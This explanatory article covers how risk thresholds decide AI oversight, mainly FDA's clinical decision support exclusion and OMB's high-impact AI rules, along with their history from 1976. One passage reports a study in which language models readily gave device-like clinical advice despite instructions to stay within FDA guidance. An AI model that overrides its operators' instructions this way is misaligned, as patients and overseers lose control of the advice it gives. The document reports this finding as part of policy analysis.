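# How risk classification thresholds decide which AI systems receive serious oversight

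## What a risk classification threshold does

Rules for artificial intelligence rarely impose the same requirements on every system. A risk classification threshold is the definition or number that determines whether a system is subject to extra oversight, such as testing before release or review by a regulator. Systems below the threshold face few of these extra requirements or none. Such thresholds appear in medical device law, governments' rules for their own software, and laws on the most powerful AI models.

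The definition of a medical device can determine which legal duties a software maker has. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples of two programs that help doctors decide what to do after a mammogram. One takes a patient's family history, earlier mammogram results and status for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from the medical record. It then recommends that the doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound. FDA does not count this program as a device, provided that the doctor can review the basis for the advice, so its maker has none of the duties that come with device status. The other program also uses the medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA counts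 this program as a device, so it may need clearance or approval before sale.

Either program could lead a doctor to skip a scan that a patient needs, but the law treats them differently because of what their makers disclose. The second program's maker does not adequately tell doctors what information the program uses, whether the data used to test it were independent of the data used to build it, or which variables led to a given recommendation. By FDA's reasoning, the maker could bring the same algorithm below the threshold by disclosing these facts.

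FDA's current line between devices and other software dates from December 2016, when Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's summary page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Such software is excluded if it meets four criteria, including the independent review that separates the two mammogram programs.

The federal government uses a different threshold for its own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for agencies' use of AI, applies a set of minimum practices only to "high-impact" uses. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines an agency's AI as high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

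### The parts of a threshold

Any risk classification has to define the unit it classifies. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online guide for developers, has them list a product's software functions and answer the questions for each function separately, so one product can have functions on both sides of the threshold. OMB classifies uses. For example, it presumes that AI translation is high-impact when the translated responses are legally binding, but that presumption would not apply to an agency that used the same model to translate its staff newsletter. A broad unit brings harmless features into review, while a narrow one can leave nobody responsible for how the pieces work together.

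Someone then has to describe the unit. In medical law, the description that counts is the intended use, the purpose a maker gives a product. *Meaning of intended uses*, a regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines this as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labeling. Their statements can show that intent, but so can the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer on the box does not necessarily determine the intended use.

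Even so, a program's real effect can differ from its stated purpose. The paper *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in the distinction between software that informs a clinical decision and software that drives it, because the law draws the distinction by purpose, while the software's influence depends on how clinicians behave. Language models make the problem worse, since free text is hard to confine to one purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular models and readily obtained device-like advice across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to stay within FDA's guidance. Because those models have long been superseded, the finding is better evidence that an instruction is little proof of compliance than of how today's models behave.

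The next part is the test itself, which may be a number, a list of uses or a judgment about a word. Small differences between systems can decide the result. FDA describes a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test, and does not intend to enforce device rules against it. A program with the same functionality that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a focus of FDA's oversight. Urgency matters to FDA because people tend to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which is called automation bias, and they do so more when they have no time to weigh anything else. The first program's lighter treatment is also less secure than that of the family-history program, because it depends on enforcement discretion, FDA's stated choice not to apply its rules. An agency can withdraw such a choice more easily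 than Congress can rewrite a definition.

The person who applies the test is usually the one who built the system or wants to use it, a practice known as self-classification. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* directs makers to a questionnaire and gives an address for those who are still unsure. In Europe, too, the developer is responsible for proper classification, according to *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective*. US agencies classify their own uses of AI. If a use is on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact, an official who thinks it does not meet the definition of high-impact must submit that conclusion in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

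Systems above the threshold are subject to assurance, which is the testing, review, monitoring and documentation meant to show that a system works and is safe enough for its use. For high-impact AI, an agency must test before deployment, write an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, monitor the system afterwards and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to comment. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must also report every high-impact use individually.

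A threshold can include a later check on the classification. OMB allows a chief AI officer to reopen any determination at any time, and it can ask to see the written reasons for leaving a use presumed to be high-impact off the high-impact list. Such checks depend on someone having described the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had not consistently published its AI uses as required. An auditor who starts from the public list cannot question the classification of a use missing from it.

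### Why regulators draw a line

Reviewing everything would be slow. FDA received Bayesian Health's application for a sepsis-flagging program on March 6, 2025 and cleared the program almost fourteen months later, on April 30, 2026. One case doesn't establish the average review time, but the number of devices is large. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 1,357 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices are on the market, 78% of them in radiology.

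The risks are also very unequal. FDA's device definition excludes some software, such as reminders that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test and alerts that a doctor has ordered the same test twice. A failure in this software causes a nuisance or at worst a delay, but a patient can die if a sepsis alarm stays silent. Reviewers who spend time on reminders have less time for alarms. FDA therefore limits its attention to device functions that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended, according to its *Digital Health Policy Navigator*. OMB likewise wants risk management to be proportionate to the anticipated risk of a use.

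### Two errors, and the trade between them

A threshold has to sort systems before anyone has examined them, when nobody yet knows their risk for certain. It will therefore miss some risky systems (false negatives) and send some safe ones to review (false positives).

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are risky and 900 are safe. With the threshold in a middle position, the test catches 70 of the risky systems, misses the other 30, and also catches 90 safe ones. A narrower definition would catch fewer systems of both kinds, and a wider one would catch more.

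| Line (all figures invented) | Systems reviewed | Risky systems caught | Risky systems missed | Safe systems reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 58 | 40 | 60 | 18 |
| Middle | 160 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Wide | 360 | 90 | 10 | 270 |

Widening the line catches more risky systems, but each additional one takes more reviews to catch. Going from the narrow line to the middle one takes 102 extra reviews and catches 30 more risky systems, or 3.4 reviews for each. Going from the middle line to the wide one takes 200 extra reviews and catches 20 more, or 10 reviews for each. Suppose a review costs *R*, a missed risky system does harm worth *H*, and a review always prevents that harm. The middle line is then better than the narrow one when *H* is more than 3.4 times *R*, and the wide line is better than the middle one when *H* is more than 10 times *R*. People who accept every figure in the table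 can still disagree about where the line belongs because they disagree about how much harm a missed system does.

If the regulator has enough staff for only 200 reviews a year, the wider threshold produces either a backlog of 160 systems or a less thorough review of every system. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better test or better information to use in it.

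A real regulator would not have the table. With the middle line, it would review 160 systems and not know that 30 of the 840 below the line were misses. To find them, someone has to check systems below the line. A random sample of 84, a tenth of those systems, would turn up about three of the misses.

The US and the EU have moved their thresholds for medical software in opposite directions. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* recounts that, until 2017, European rules let clinicians use decision-support software without the CE certification that medical devices need. Congress narrowed the American definition of a medical device, and months later the EU's Medical Device Regulation widened the European one to include such software. In effect, Congress accepted more misses in return for fewer needless reviews, and the EU did the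 reverse.

### Four reasons why a risky system escapes review

The 30 missed systems look alike in the table, but they could have got there in different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

Sometimes the rule excludes a system on purpose. OMB's policy does not cover AI that is part of a national security system or most research, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. These exemptions do not imply that the systems are harmless. A deliberate exclusion is easy to recognize because there is a written exemption and a record that the system met its conditions.

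Honest mistakes in classification are harder to establish. An official may misread the definition, or not know what the software does once staff begin to use it. Such errors would probably run both ways, with some safe systems placed under heavier oversight, and people would probably correct them when somebody pointed them out. Reasons written down at the time of the decision help a good deal in showing whether a mistake was honest.

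Gaming means changing a system's description, design or paperwork to get below a threshold without lowering its risk. The evidence usually comes from a series of documents. A mistake is less plausible if a company's sales material promises a diagnosis while its label offers "information", or if an agency rewrites a use case after learning what compliance would cost, without changing the software. A run of errors that all favor lighter oversight also makes a mistake less plausible, although a shared misreading could produce the same pattern. Gaming differs from ignoring the rule, which means selling a system that is still above the threshold without meeting the requirements. Bobby Reddy Jr., the chief executive of Prenosis, complained to MedTech Dive that some companies were marketing AI products without authorization, which would be an example of ignoring the rule. Reddy had a commercial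 interest in saying so, since Prenosis had obtained authorization for its own sepsis tool in April 2024.

Finally, the rule may change while the system stays the same. OMB's 2025 policy replaced its 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had attached duties to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. A threshold can also shift through interpretation, without a new statute or policy. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that non-device software could previously offer doctors only a list of treatment recommendations, but FDA now declines to enforce its rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds that under FDA's current approach, a risk score no longer disqualifies software from this leniency.

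OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for federal employment decisions, including pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if "supporting" an evaluation is less than being a principal basis for it, which is open to interpretation. Timing is the best evidence that systems were relabeled because a rule or its interpretation changed, since many unrelated systems then change labels soon afterward with no change in their software.

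The four explanations can be hard to separate. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general examined a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general believed the program met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from the agency's public inventory. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, which supports the inspector general's view. But the managers may have reasoned that a flag only starts an inquiry and so is not a principal basis for any decision.

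The pilot exemption might also apply, though FedScoop mentions no certification by a chief AI officer. The missing inventory entry fits disorganization at least as well as an attempt to avoid scrutiny, because the SBA had published its first inventory only that March, two months late, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. On this record, a mistake or a disputed reading is slightly more likely than gaming. A dated pilot certificate would change that assessment, as would an earlier document in which the managers described the model as grounds for denying or recovering loans. The SBA has agreed to set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, which should at least leave a written record next time.

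## How medical software was divided into devices and decision support, 1976 to 2016

Medical technology was still largely analog when Congress gave FDA authority over devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Kadakia, Patel and Shah (2020) write in *Advancing digital health*. The legal definition of a device, as quoted in FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015), covers an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant" or similar article that the maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software has no obvious place in that list, but FDA treats it as a device if it has a medical purpose. A program that interprets heart tracings is a device whether it runs on a phone or a desktop computer.

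The 1976 law also automatically placed any type of device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976 in class III, the class for the highest risks, as FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) explains. Such a device needs premarket approval unless FDA reclassifies it. A company with a new kind of diagnostic program therefore had no device duties if the program did not count as a device, but by default had the same duties as the maker of a novel implant if it did. Over the next forty years FDA, a group of health informatics bodies and finally Congress each tried to define which software did not need these requirements.

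### Room for a competent human

Regulators first worried about software inside machines. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose defective software caused several fatal overdoses. A program that just prints advice, by contrast, can harm a patient only if someone acts on that advice, and FDA's first policy on software gave that person a central role.

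FDA published the policy as a draft in 1987 and restated it in a second draft in 1989. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list four groups of computer products that FDA excused from registration, listing and notification before sale:

- general-purpose products
- products that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
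- products for teaching and non-clinical research
- products that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

Makers had to notify the FDA before selling software that excluded human intervention or was substantially equivalent to an existing product. Software that fit none of these descriptions needed premarket approval.

FDA gave up little oversight by exempting general-purpose, home-made and teaching software. A spreadsheet has no medical purpose, a doctor who writes a program for the practice is already responsible for the patients there, and teaching software isn't used to treat patients. The exemption for human intervention mattered far more, because it covered commercial products sold for use in patient care. It applied to expert systems, which are programs that apply stored medical knowledge to the facts of a case.

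Two hypothetical programs calculate a drug dose from figures a nurse types in. The first sets the infusion pump automatically, so nobody can intervene, and its maker has to notify FDA. The second shows the dose on a screen and is exempt because the nurse can refuse to give it. The second program is exempt even if both contain the same error and calculate the same fatal dose.

One advantage of the test was that a company could apply it without knowing how often its program was wrong. But the test ignored how badly an error could harm a patient, and people who have the chance to intervene do not always do so. A nurse who has thirty patients and cannot see the calculation may simply give what the screen shows. The software industry later addressed some of what the test left out. According to Health Data Management's *Industry group issues its clinical decision support guidelines*, the CDS Coalition's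 voluntary guidelines ask for competent human intervention, but also for transparent software and enough time for the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation.

FDA also had an older rule that overlapped with the exemption. It traditionally regulated stand-alone software that analyzes data from a medical device as an accessory to that device, or as device software in its own right. An accessory usually takes the class of its parent device, and software that uses data from several devices takes the class of the riskiest one. A program that marked suspicious spots on a scan could therefore be regulated as an accessory even if a radiologist checked every mark, while a program that used typed-in symptoms could be exempt. Regulation thus depended on the source of the data as well as on human involvement, and Congress addressed both in 2016.

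### How a draft governed practice

FDA never finalized the 1989 draft, but Watson and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that sold FDA-regulated treatment software, describe it as the agency's operational policy for almost 20 years. The draft could serve as policy because companies and FDA both acted on it. A company whose product fitted an exemption had no reason to file anything, and FDA had little reason to look for products it had offered to exempt. The statute did not change, so an exempt program could still be a device in law, and if it was a new kind of device, it was in class III.

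Keeping the threshold in draft also bypassed the public procedure for making a formal rule. In *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation*, Leflar (1989) argued that Congress had designed the 1976 law to keep FDA accountable to the public, and that FDA had strayed far from that design, in his view illegally. He was writing about device regulation in general, but a threshold that never leaves draft is a fair example of the problem.

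By 1996 FDA officials wanted a firmer policy on stand-alone decision support. Tom Shope, who ran the agency's electronics and computer science division, told the trade magazine MD+DI that FDA needed to decide how to regulate such software. His colleague Harvey Rudolph expected that a policy might come "fairly quickly" after a public meeting, according to MD+DI's *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway?*. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) reported that FDA and the National Library of Medicine had scheduled the meeting for September 3 and 4.

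The prospect of FDA regulation frightened hospitals. *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997) warned readers that the program running their patient records and billing "could soon become illegal". The warning was overdone, since FDA was only considering standards at that point, but it suggests how broadly people thought a definition based on medical purpose might apply once FDA stopped exempting most of the software that met it.

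### The 1997 proposal

A consortium of professional bodies responded to FDA with its own scheme. *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) presented it on behalf of organizations that included the American Medical Informatics Association and the Medical Library Association. The American Nurses Association and the American College of Physicians were among those that helped with the recommendations or endorsed them. These groups largely represented people who used or studied clinical software, and they wanted FDA to exempt most of it.

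The consortium proposed four categories of risk and four matching levels of monitoring and regulation. The FDA would concentrate on systems that combined the highest clinical risk with little opportunity for competent human intervention. This fixed a weakness of the 1987 test by counting the severity of a possible error as well as the chance of catching it. In the infusion example, the program that displays a dose would no longer go without oversight just because a nurse reads the screen.

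The consortium recommended local oversight for most other systems and asked developers to adopt a code of good business practices. It favored local oversight partly because FDA had the budget and staff to regulate only a limited number of systems well. The consortium also tied the level of oversight to a system's risk in a given setting, rather than to the product alone. FDA gives a product one classification for all buyers, but a hospital can assess the product as its own staff have configured it and connected it to the laboratory system, which may be the source of the risk.

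Local review has weaknesses that the consortium's scheme would have had to address. A committee in one hospital sees only that hospital's failures, so a fault that appears once a year in each of fifty hospitals may look like bad luck in all of them. The hospital has also usually paid for the system already, which gives its reviewers a reason to be satisfied with it.

FDA did not adopt the proposal as its own policy, and the quick decision Rudolph had hoped for did not come. In 2015, FDA acknowledged that it had never issued an overarching software policy.

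### Withdrawal without a replacement

According to FDA's own histories, official notice of the draft policy's withdrawal came on January 5, 2005. FDA may have withdrawn the policy earlier, because the notice is an entry in its *Annual Comprehensive List of Guidance Documents at the Food and Drug Administration* (2005), which updated a list from October 2001 and included some documents withdrawn before the new list appeared. The policy lasted about 15 years from the 1989 draft to the notice, or 17 from the 1987 draft, so "almost 20 years" is a slight overstatement.

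FDA later explained that computer products had become so numerous and varied since 1989 that a single policy for all of them would be impractical. That is a reasonable ground for dropping an old test, but FDA did not replace it with another general test. *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, says that FDA even removed the draft from its website and describes the industry as left "somewhat in the dark". After the withdrawal, companies that had put programs on sale under the human-intervention exemption could no longer point to a published reason for not having filed, even though the programs' code had not changed.

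### One type of software at a time

FDA then began to sort software by type, starting with medical device data systems, which transfer, store, convert or display readings from medical devices without changing the readings or controlling the devices. These systems were in class III because they were a product type newer than 1976. In February 2011 FDA moved them to class I and exempted them from premarket notification, though their makers still had to register, report adverse events and follow quality rules.

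This time FDA based the classification on what would happen to a patient if the product failed to perform as specified. It reasoned that a data system adds no new algorithm, so the main danger is lost or garbled data, which ordinary quality rules can control. One commenter wanted class II with technical standards, because a data system has to send signals to the device it reads from. FDA replied that the systems were passive and that their protocols changed too often for special requirements to be of much use.

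FDA had planned to require notification for data systems meant for people other than health professionals. It dropped the plan, partly because it knew of no reported adverse events. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety if FDA had not been policing the products, and companies that had never dealt with FDA were probably not reporting failures to it. In MD+DI's *Device Data Systems* (2011), Greg Levine, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, called FDA's position "a bit of a shell game" because by law any unclassified device was in class III, yet FDA had said it would not regulate such software.

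The 2011 rule did not ease requirements for decision support software, which draws conclusions from data. Any data system with a use beyond those the rule listed stayed in class III.

Phone apps then forced FDA to decide which ones to regulate. It issued a draft policy on mobile medical apps in July 2011 and a final one in September 2013, according to Cooley's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Regarding Mobile Medical Applications*. The final policy sorted apps into three groups: those that are not devices, low-risk devices that FDA would leave alone under enforcement discretion, and "mobile medical apps", which FDA would regulate because a malfunction could endanger a patient. FDA said that most apps on the market belonged to the first two groups.

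Whether an app counted as a device depended largely on its intended use. In FDA's example, an app that switches on a phone's light is not a device if the company sells it for lighting up a room, but it is a device, similar to an ophthalmoscope, if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients. The policy also excluded app stores from the definition of a manufacturer if they only distributed apps. Although FDA insisted that the platform did not affect whether software was a device, the policy was written for a particular platform. FDA published no guidance specifically on decision support until after Congress had legislated.

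### The 2014 report

Congress had asked for a broader answer in 2012, when Senators Orrin Hatch and Michael Bennet got a working group on health software written into that year's FDA law, according to Thompson's *Working Out the Bugs*. In 2014 FDA published a joint report on health IT with the Federal Communications Commission and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which promotes digital health records. Alexander Friedman of the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter describes the report in a white paper on the website of HIMSS, a health IT association.

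The agencies divided software functions into administrative, health management and medical device functions. They put most decision support under health management and judged its safety risk to be low. They conceded that some of it might meet the legal definition of a device, but considered the benefits large enough that FDA should focus elsewhere. Their examples of device functions were detecting abnormalities in images, sending remote alarms from bedside monitors, and planning and controlling robotic surgery.

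For software outside the device category, the agencies relied on quality management, standards, testing against those standards, and shared learning from errors. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) summarized the plan as voluntary standards and industry testing, coordinated by ONC, for the vast majority of health IT.

The agencies had changed their reason for exempting decision support. In 1987 FDA exempted a program because a competent person could intervene, whereas in 2014 the agencies did so because they thought most such programs were low-risk and useful. The newer reason is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to apply to a particular product, because a company with an unusual program could not tell from a claim about most programs whether its own was included.

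In June 2014, FDA proposed to stop enforcing even the class I rules on data systems, though Fierce Biotech noted that it still claimed the right to regulate them. A little over three years earlier, these systems had been subject to premarket approval.

### The campaign for a statute

The campaign for a new law grew while FDA was already giup oversight of most of the disputed software. Its supporters wanted to stop a future FDA from reclaiming that oversight. Representative Marsha Blackburn introduced the SOFTWARE Act on October 22, 2013, about a month after FDA finished its policy on apps. ProPublica's *H.R.3303* lists 38 cosponsors, 24 Republicans and 14 Democrats. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, explained that the bill would largely turn FDA's existing guidance into binding law, so the agency could not change it later.

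Blackburn's bill sorted software into "clinical", "health" and "medical", and left FDA to regulate only the last group. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the regulation of health software four weeks later. Early in 2014 Senators Deb Fischer and Angus King followed with the PROTECT Act, which used the same approach but tried to answer some criticisms of the House bill. IBM and Verizon were among its backers, according to The Gray Sheet's *Health IT Deregulation Bill Introduced In Senate, With Powerful Industry Backers*.

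IBM hoped to sell Watson, the question-answering system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to doctors as a diagnostic aid. The Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* describes a two-year lobbying push that would let Watson largely escape regulation if it succeeded.

Press reports show that IBM pressed hard for the change, but not how much it spent on it. Fierce Biotech's *How should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?* attributes $5 million of lobbying in one year to the effort to spare Watson scrutiny. But Fierce Healthcare, citing the health news site STAT, puts IBM's lobbying from 2013 to June 2017 at $26.4 million, and IBM said that only a fraction of its lobbying spending went on health software. This averages nearly $6 million a year, so the $5 million was probably IBM's whole lobbying bill for the year.

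Developers were split between those who thought FDA guidance was sufficient and those who wanted to overhaul a law that predated their products, according to a Bloomberg BNA report excerpted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Consumer groups wrote a letter opposing the PROTECT Act. The Gray Sheet's *Health IT Reg Bill Sparks Debate* reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, worked behind the scenes on what it called technical concerns.

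Companies could have cited the fate of the 1989 draft as evidence that FDA could remove a threshold with an entry in a list and leave a whole industry without a test. Skeptics could have used it to argue that a definition of low-risk software can become outdated within fifteen years, so someone should be able to withdraw it. The skeptics' argument looks stronger because software changes so fast. The companies' complaint was also fair, since FDA had gone more than a decade without answering a question that its own officials had called pressing in 1996.

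The bills of 2015 moved toward the eventual compromise. In April Hatch and Bennet reintroduced their MEDTECH Act, meant to carry out the 2012 working group's recommendations. In May a new SOFTWARE Act defined "health software" partly by the data it analyzed. According to ProPublica's *H.R.2396*, the definition excluded software that analyzes data from a diagnostic test or a signal-gathering system. This exclusion resembled FDA's old accessory rule and gave companies a more definite criterion than whether a human might intervene.

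House leaders folded a version of Blackburn's text into the 21st Century Cures Act, a large bill meant to speed up the development of drugs and devices. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software* reported that Blackburn called her text the linchpin of the act. In late November 2016, shortly before a House vote on the compromise bill due on the 30th, Medtech Insight's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported that lobbyists for decision-support software were "delighted". The act became law in December.

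### From exemption to exclusion

Section 3060 of the act excluded other types of software from the device definition, such as data systems, along with decision support that meets the four criteria. For many products, little changed in practice. Watson and colleagues observe that FDA was already leaving many of the excluded types alone under its risk-based approach.

The legal position changed much more, because FDA can end enforcement discretion by revising its guidance but cannot revise a statute. Section 3060 lets FDA regulate excluded software again only if the agency finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and then issues a formal order. Congress also barred FDA from reviewing the unregulated parts of a product that has regulated parts.

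Under enforcement discretion, a company and FDA could argue about how dangerous a program was. After 2016, they had to argue first about whether it met the statute's criteria for exclusion. FDA cannot regulate a program that meets every criterion, even a worrying one, unless the agency can make its formal finding. If a program misses one criterion, it remains a device even if it is harmless, and its maker still depends on FDA's leniency.

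In one respect, Congress set a stricter condition in Section 3060 than FDA had in 1987. The old exemption required only that a competent person have an opportunity to intervene, and a doctor reading the program's output could meet that requirement even if the program was opaque. Section 3060 also requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, and the two mammogram programs differ on this point. IBM did not get the complete protection it had wanted for Watson, Fierce Healthcare reported, and it kept lobbying while FDA prepared its guidance on interpreting the new criteria.

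## The four criteria that keep decision-support software out of device law

Congress wrote the 2016 exclusion for decision support as one long sentence of the U.S. Code, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA splits the sentence into four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
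2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

A medical program that fails any one of these criteria remains a device. All four depend on what the maker intends the software to do, so a program can meet the last one even if doctors never open the explanation.

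### Images, signals and patterns

Under the first criterion, analyzing a medical image, signal or pattern can be enough to make a program a device. FDA counts scans as medical images, as well as ordinary photographs that the software analyzes for a medical purpose. Signals include the raw response of a laboratory instrument and the output of a sensor on the body. A pattern is a series of measurements, such as a heart tracing.

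A program can meet the criteria if it takes a blood glucose result and a diagnosis of prediabetes from the medical record and lists next steps for the doctor. A program that checks the output of a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and notifies the doctor of possible low blood sugar does not meet them, because the monitor's repeated readings form a pattern.

FDA acknowledges that sampling ranges along a continuum from a single sample to continuous sampling, and its examples are hard to reduce to a rule. A program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several IV fluids passes. Another fails because it estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of readings of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. In January 2026 FDA added that occasional readings, such as vital signs taken at a clinic visit, generally do not form a pattern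 by themselves. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as more of a clarification than a change.

This criterion applies regardless of how well a program explains itself. An image analyzer that shows every step of its reasoning is still a device, but a program that works from the radiologist's written report on the same image can be excluded. The distinction has some safety value, because in the second case a trained person has already interpreted the image.

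### Medical information

The second criterion covers inputs such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies. In 2022 FDA limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear what that included. FDA now also accepts less commonly discussed information if well-understood sources, such as textbooks or guidelines, support its relevance to the patient's care.

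Flagging low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin does not make a program a device in FDA's view, because a potassium level in the medical record is a qualifying input. An input does not qualify if nobody can verify its source or relevance. FDA's example is a program that drafts a radiology report and bases a specific diagnosis on information that cannot be traced to accepted sources.

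Every program on FDA's list of 32 device examples that fails this criterion also fails another, because it analyzes an image, signal or pattern. The criterion therefore matters mostly for new kinds of input. This is awkward for machine learning because when a model finds a predictor nobody knew about, no textbook supports that predictor's relevance.

### Recommendations to a health professional

The third criterion requires the recipient of the advice to be a licensed, registered or certified professional, which includes nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. FDA also requires the software to inform the professional's judgment, not replace or direct it. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) meets this requirement, but an alarm that detects a possible stroke or sepsis does not, because FDA regards the alarm as a specific diagnostic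 output or directive.

Patients and family caregivers are not health professionals, so software that gives them medical recommendations is a device even if it clearly explains the basis for them. FDA's example is a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise. A checker for known drug interactions can be excluded when a pharmacist uses it, but not if its maker sells it to patients for the same purpose.

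FDA does not enforce device rules against some patient software, because its older policies on mobile apps and low-risk products still apply. According to JD Supra's *New Set of Guidance from FDA Provides*, FDA's 2019 draft guidance gave simple examples, including a program that reminded patients how and when to take a prescribed drug and another that helped them choose a cold or allergy medicine to buy. Such software can escape enforcement, but its maker cannot claim the decision-support exclusion.

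### A basis the professional can review

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers disclose the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should flag relevant missing information, such as a test result. Makers may use another approach if it allows independent review.

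Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor sees. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments. The cancer program is not regulated as a device because it identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and indicates which ones best match the patient. The depression program does not make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

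Neither outcome depends on how good the ranking is. A doctor with enough time could discover that the cancer program relied on a small study or on patients unlike the one being treated. But the doctor would have to trust the maker's account of how the program performed, because FDA does not review excluded software before sale.

FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet this criterion, no matter how much information it provides, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it.

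To Gonzalez and Newberger, the disclosures FDA recommended in 2022 seemed virtually impossible to make. In the 2026 version, FDA asks makers to provide a summary at a level of detail that suits the user, put the most useful information first and avoid overload. That should help companies protect proprietary methods, although FDA still expects an adequate explanation.

### How the line moved before 2026

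Under FDA's first draft interpretation, published in December 2017, a professional had to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The test did not vary with the stakes, so a program that suggested allergy treatments had to be as reviewable as one that suggested chemotherapy.

The revised draft of September 2019 considered risk using two factors from an international framework for medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*: how significant the software's information is to the decision, and how serious the patient's condition is. FDA planned to leave alone devices that only informed the care of patients with non-serious conditions. It still intended to regulate software that informed the care of seriously ill patients if the professional could not review its basis.

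The FDA dropped this approach in its final guidance of September 2022 and focused on the form and timing of the output. Software counted as a device if it gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported time-critical decisions. A program that recommended one allergy drug was therefore a device, while one that ranked several chemotherapy drugs could be excluded. A company could apply the test by checking what its software displayed, but the result was a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

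Some companies welcomed the clarity, including the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms for heart tracings, and Bayesian Health, which makes the sepsis program that FDA cleared in 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Both worked on products that were likely to be devices anyway, so they had less to lose from a strict reading than makers of simpler decision support.

### The 2023 petitions

The CDS Coalition, the industry group behind the voluntary guidelines on human intervention, petitioned FDA on February 6, 2023 to withdraw the guidance and propose it again. It wanted FDA to accept that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and still be excluded from device law, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. The coalition called the guidance an "end run" around the 2016 act, according to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*.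 It also objected that the final text differed too much from the draft the public had commented on.

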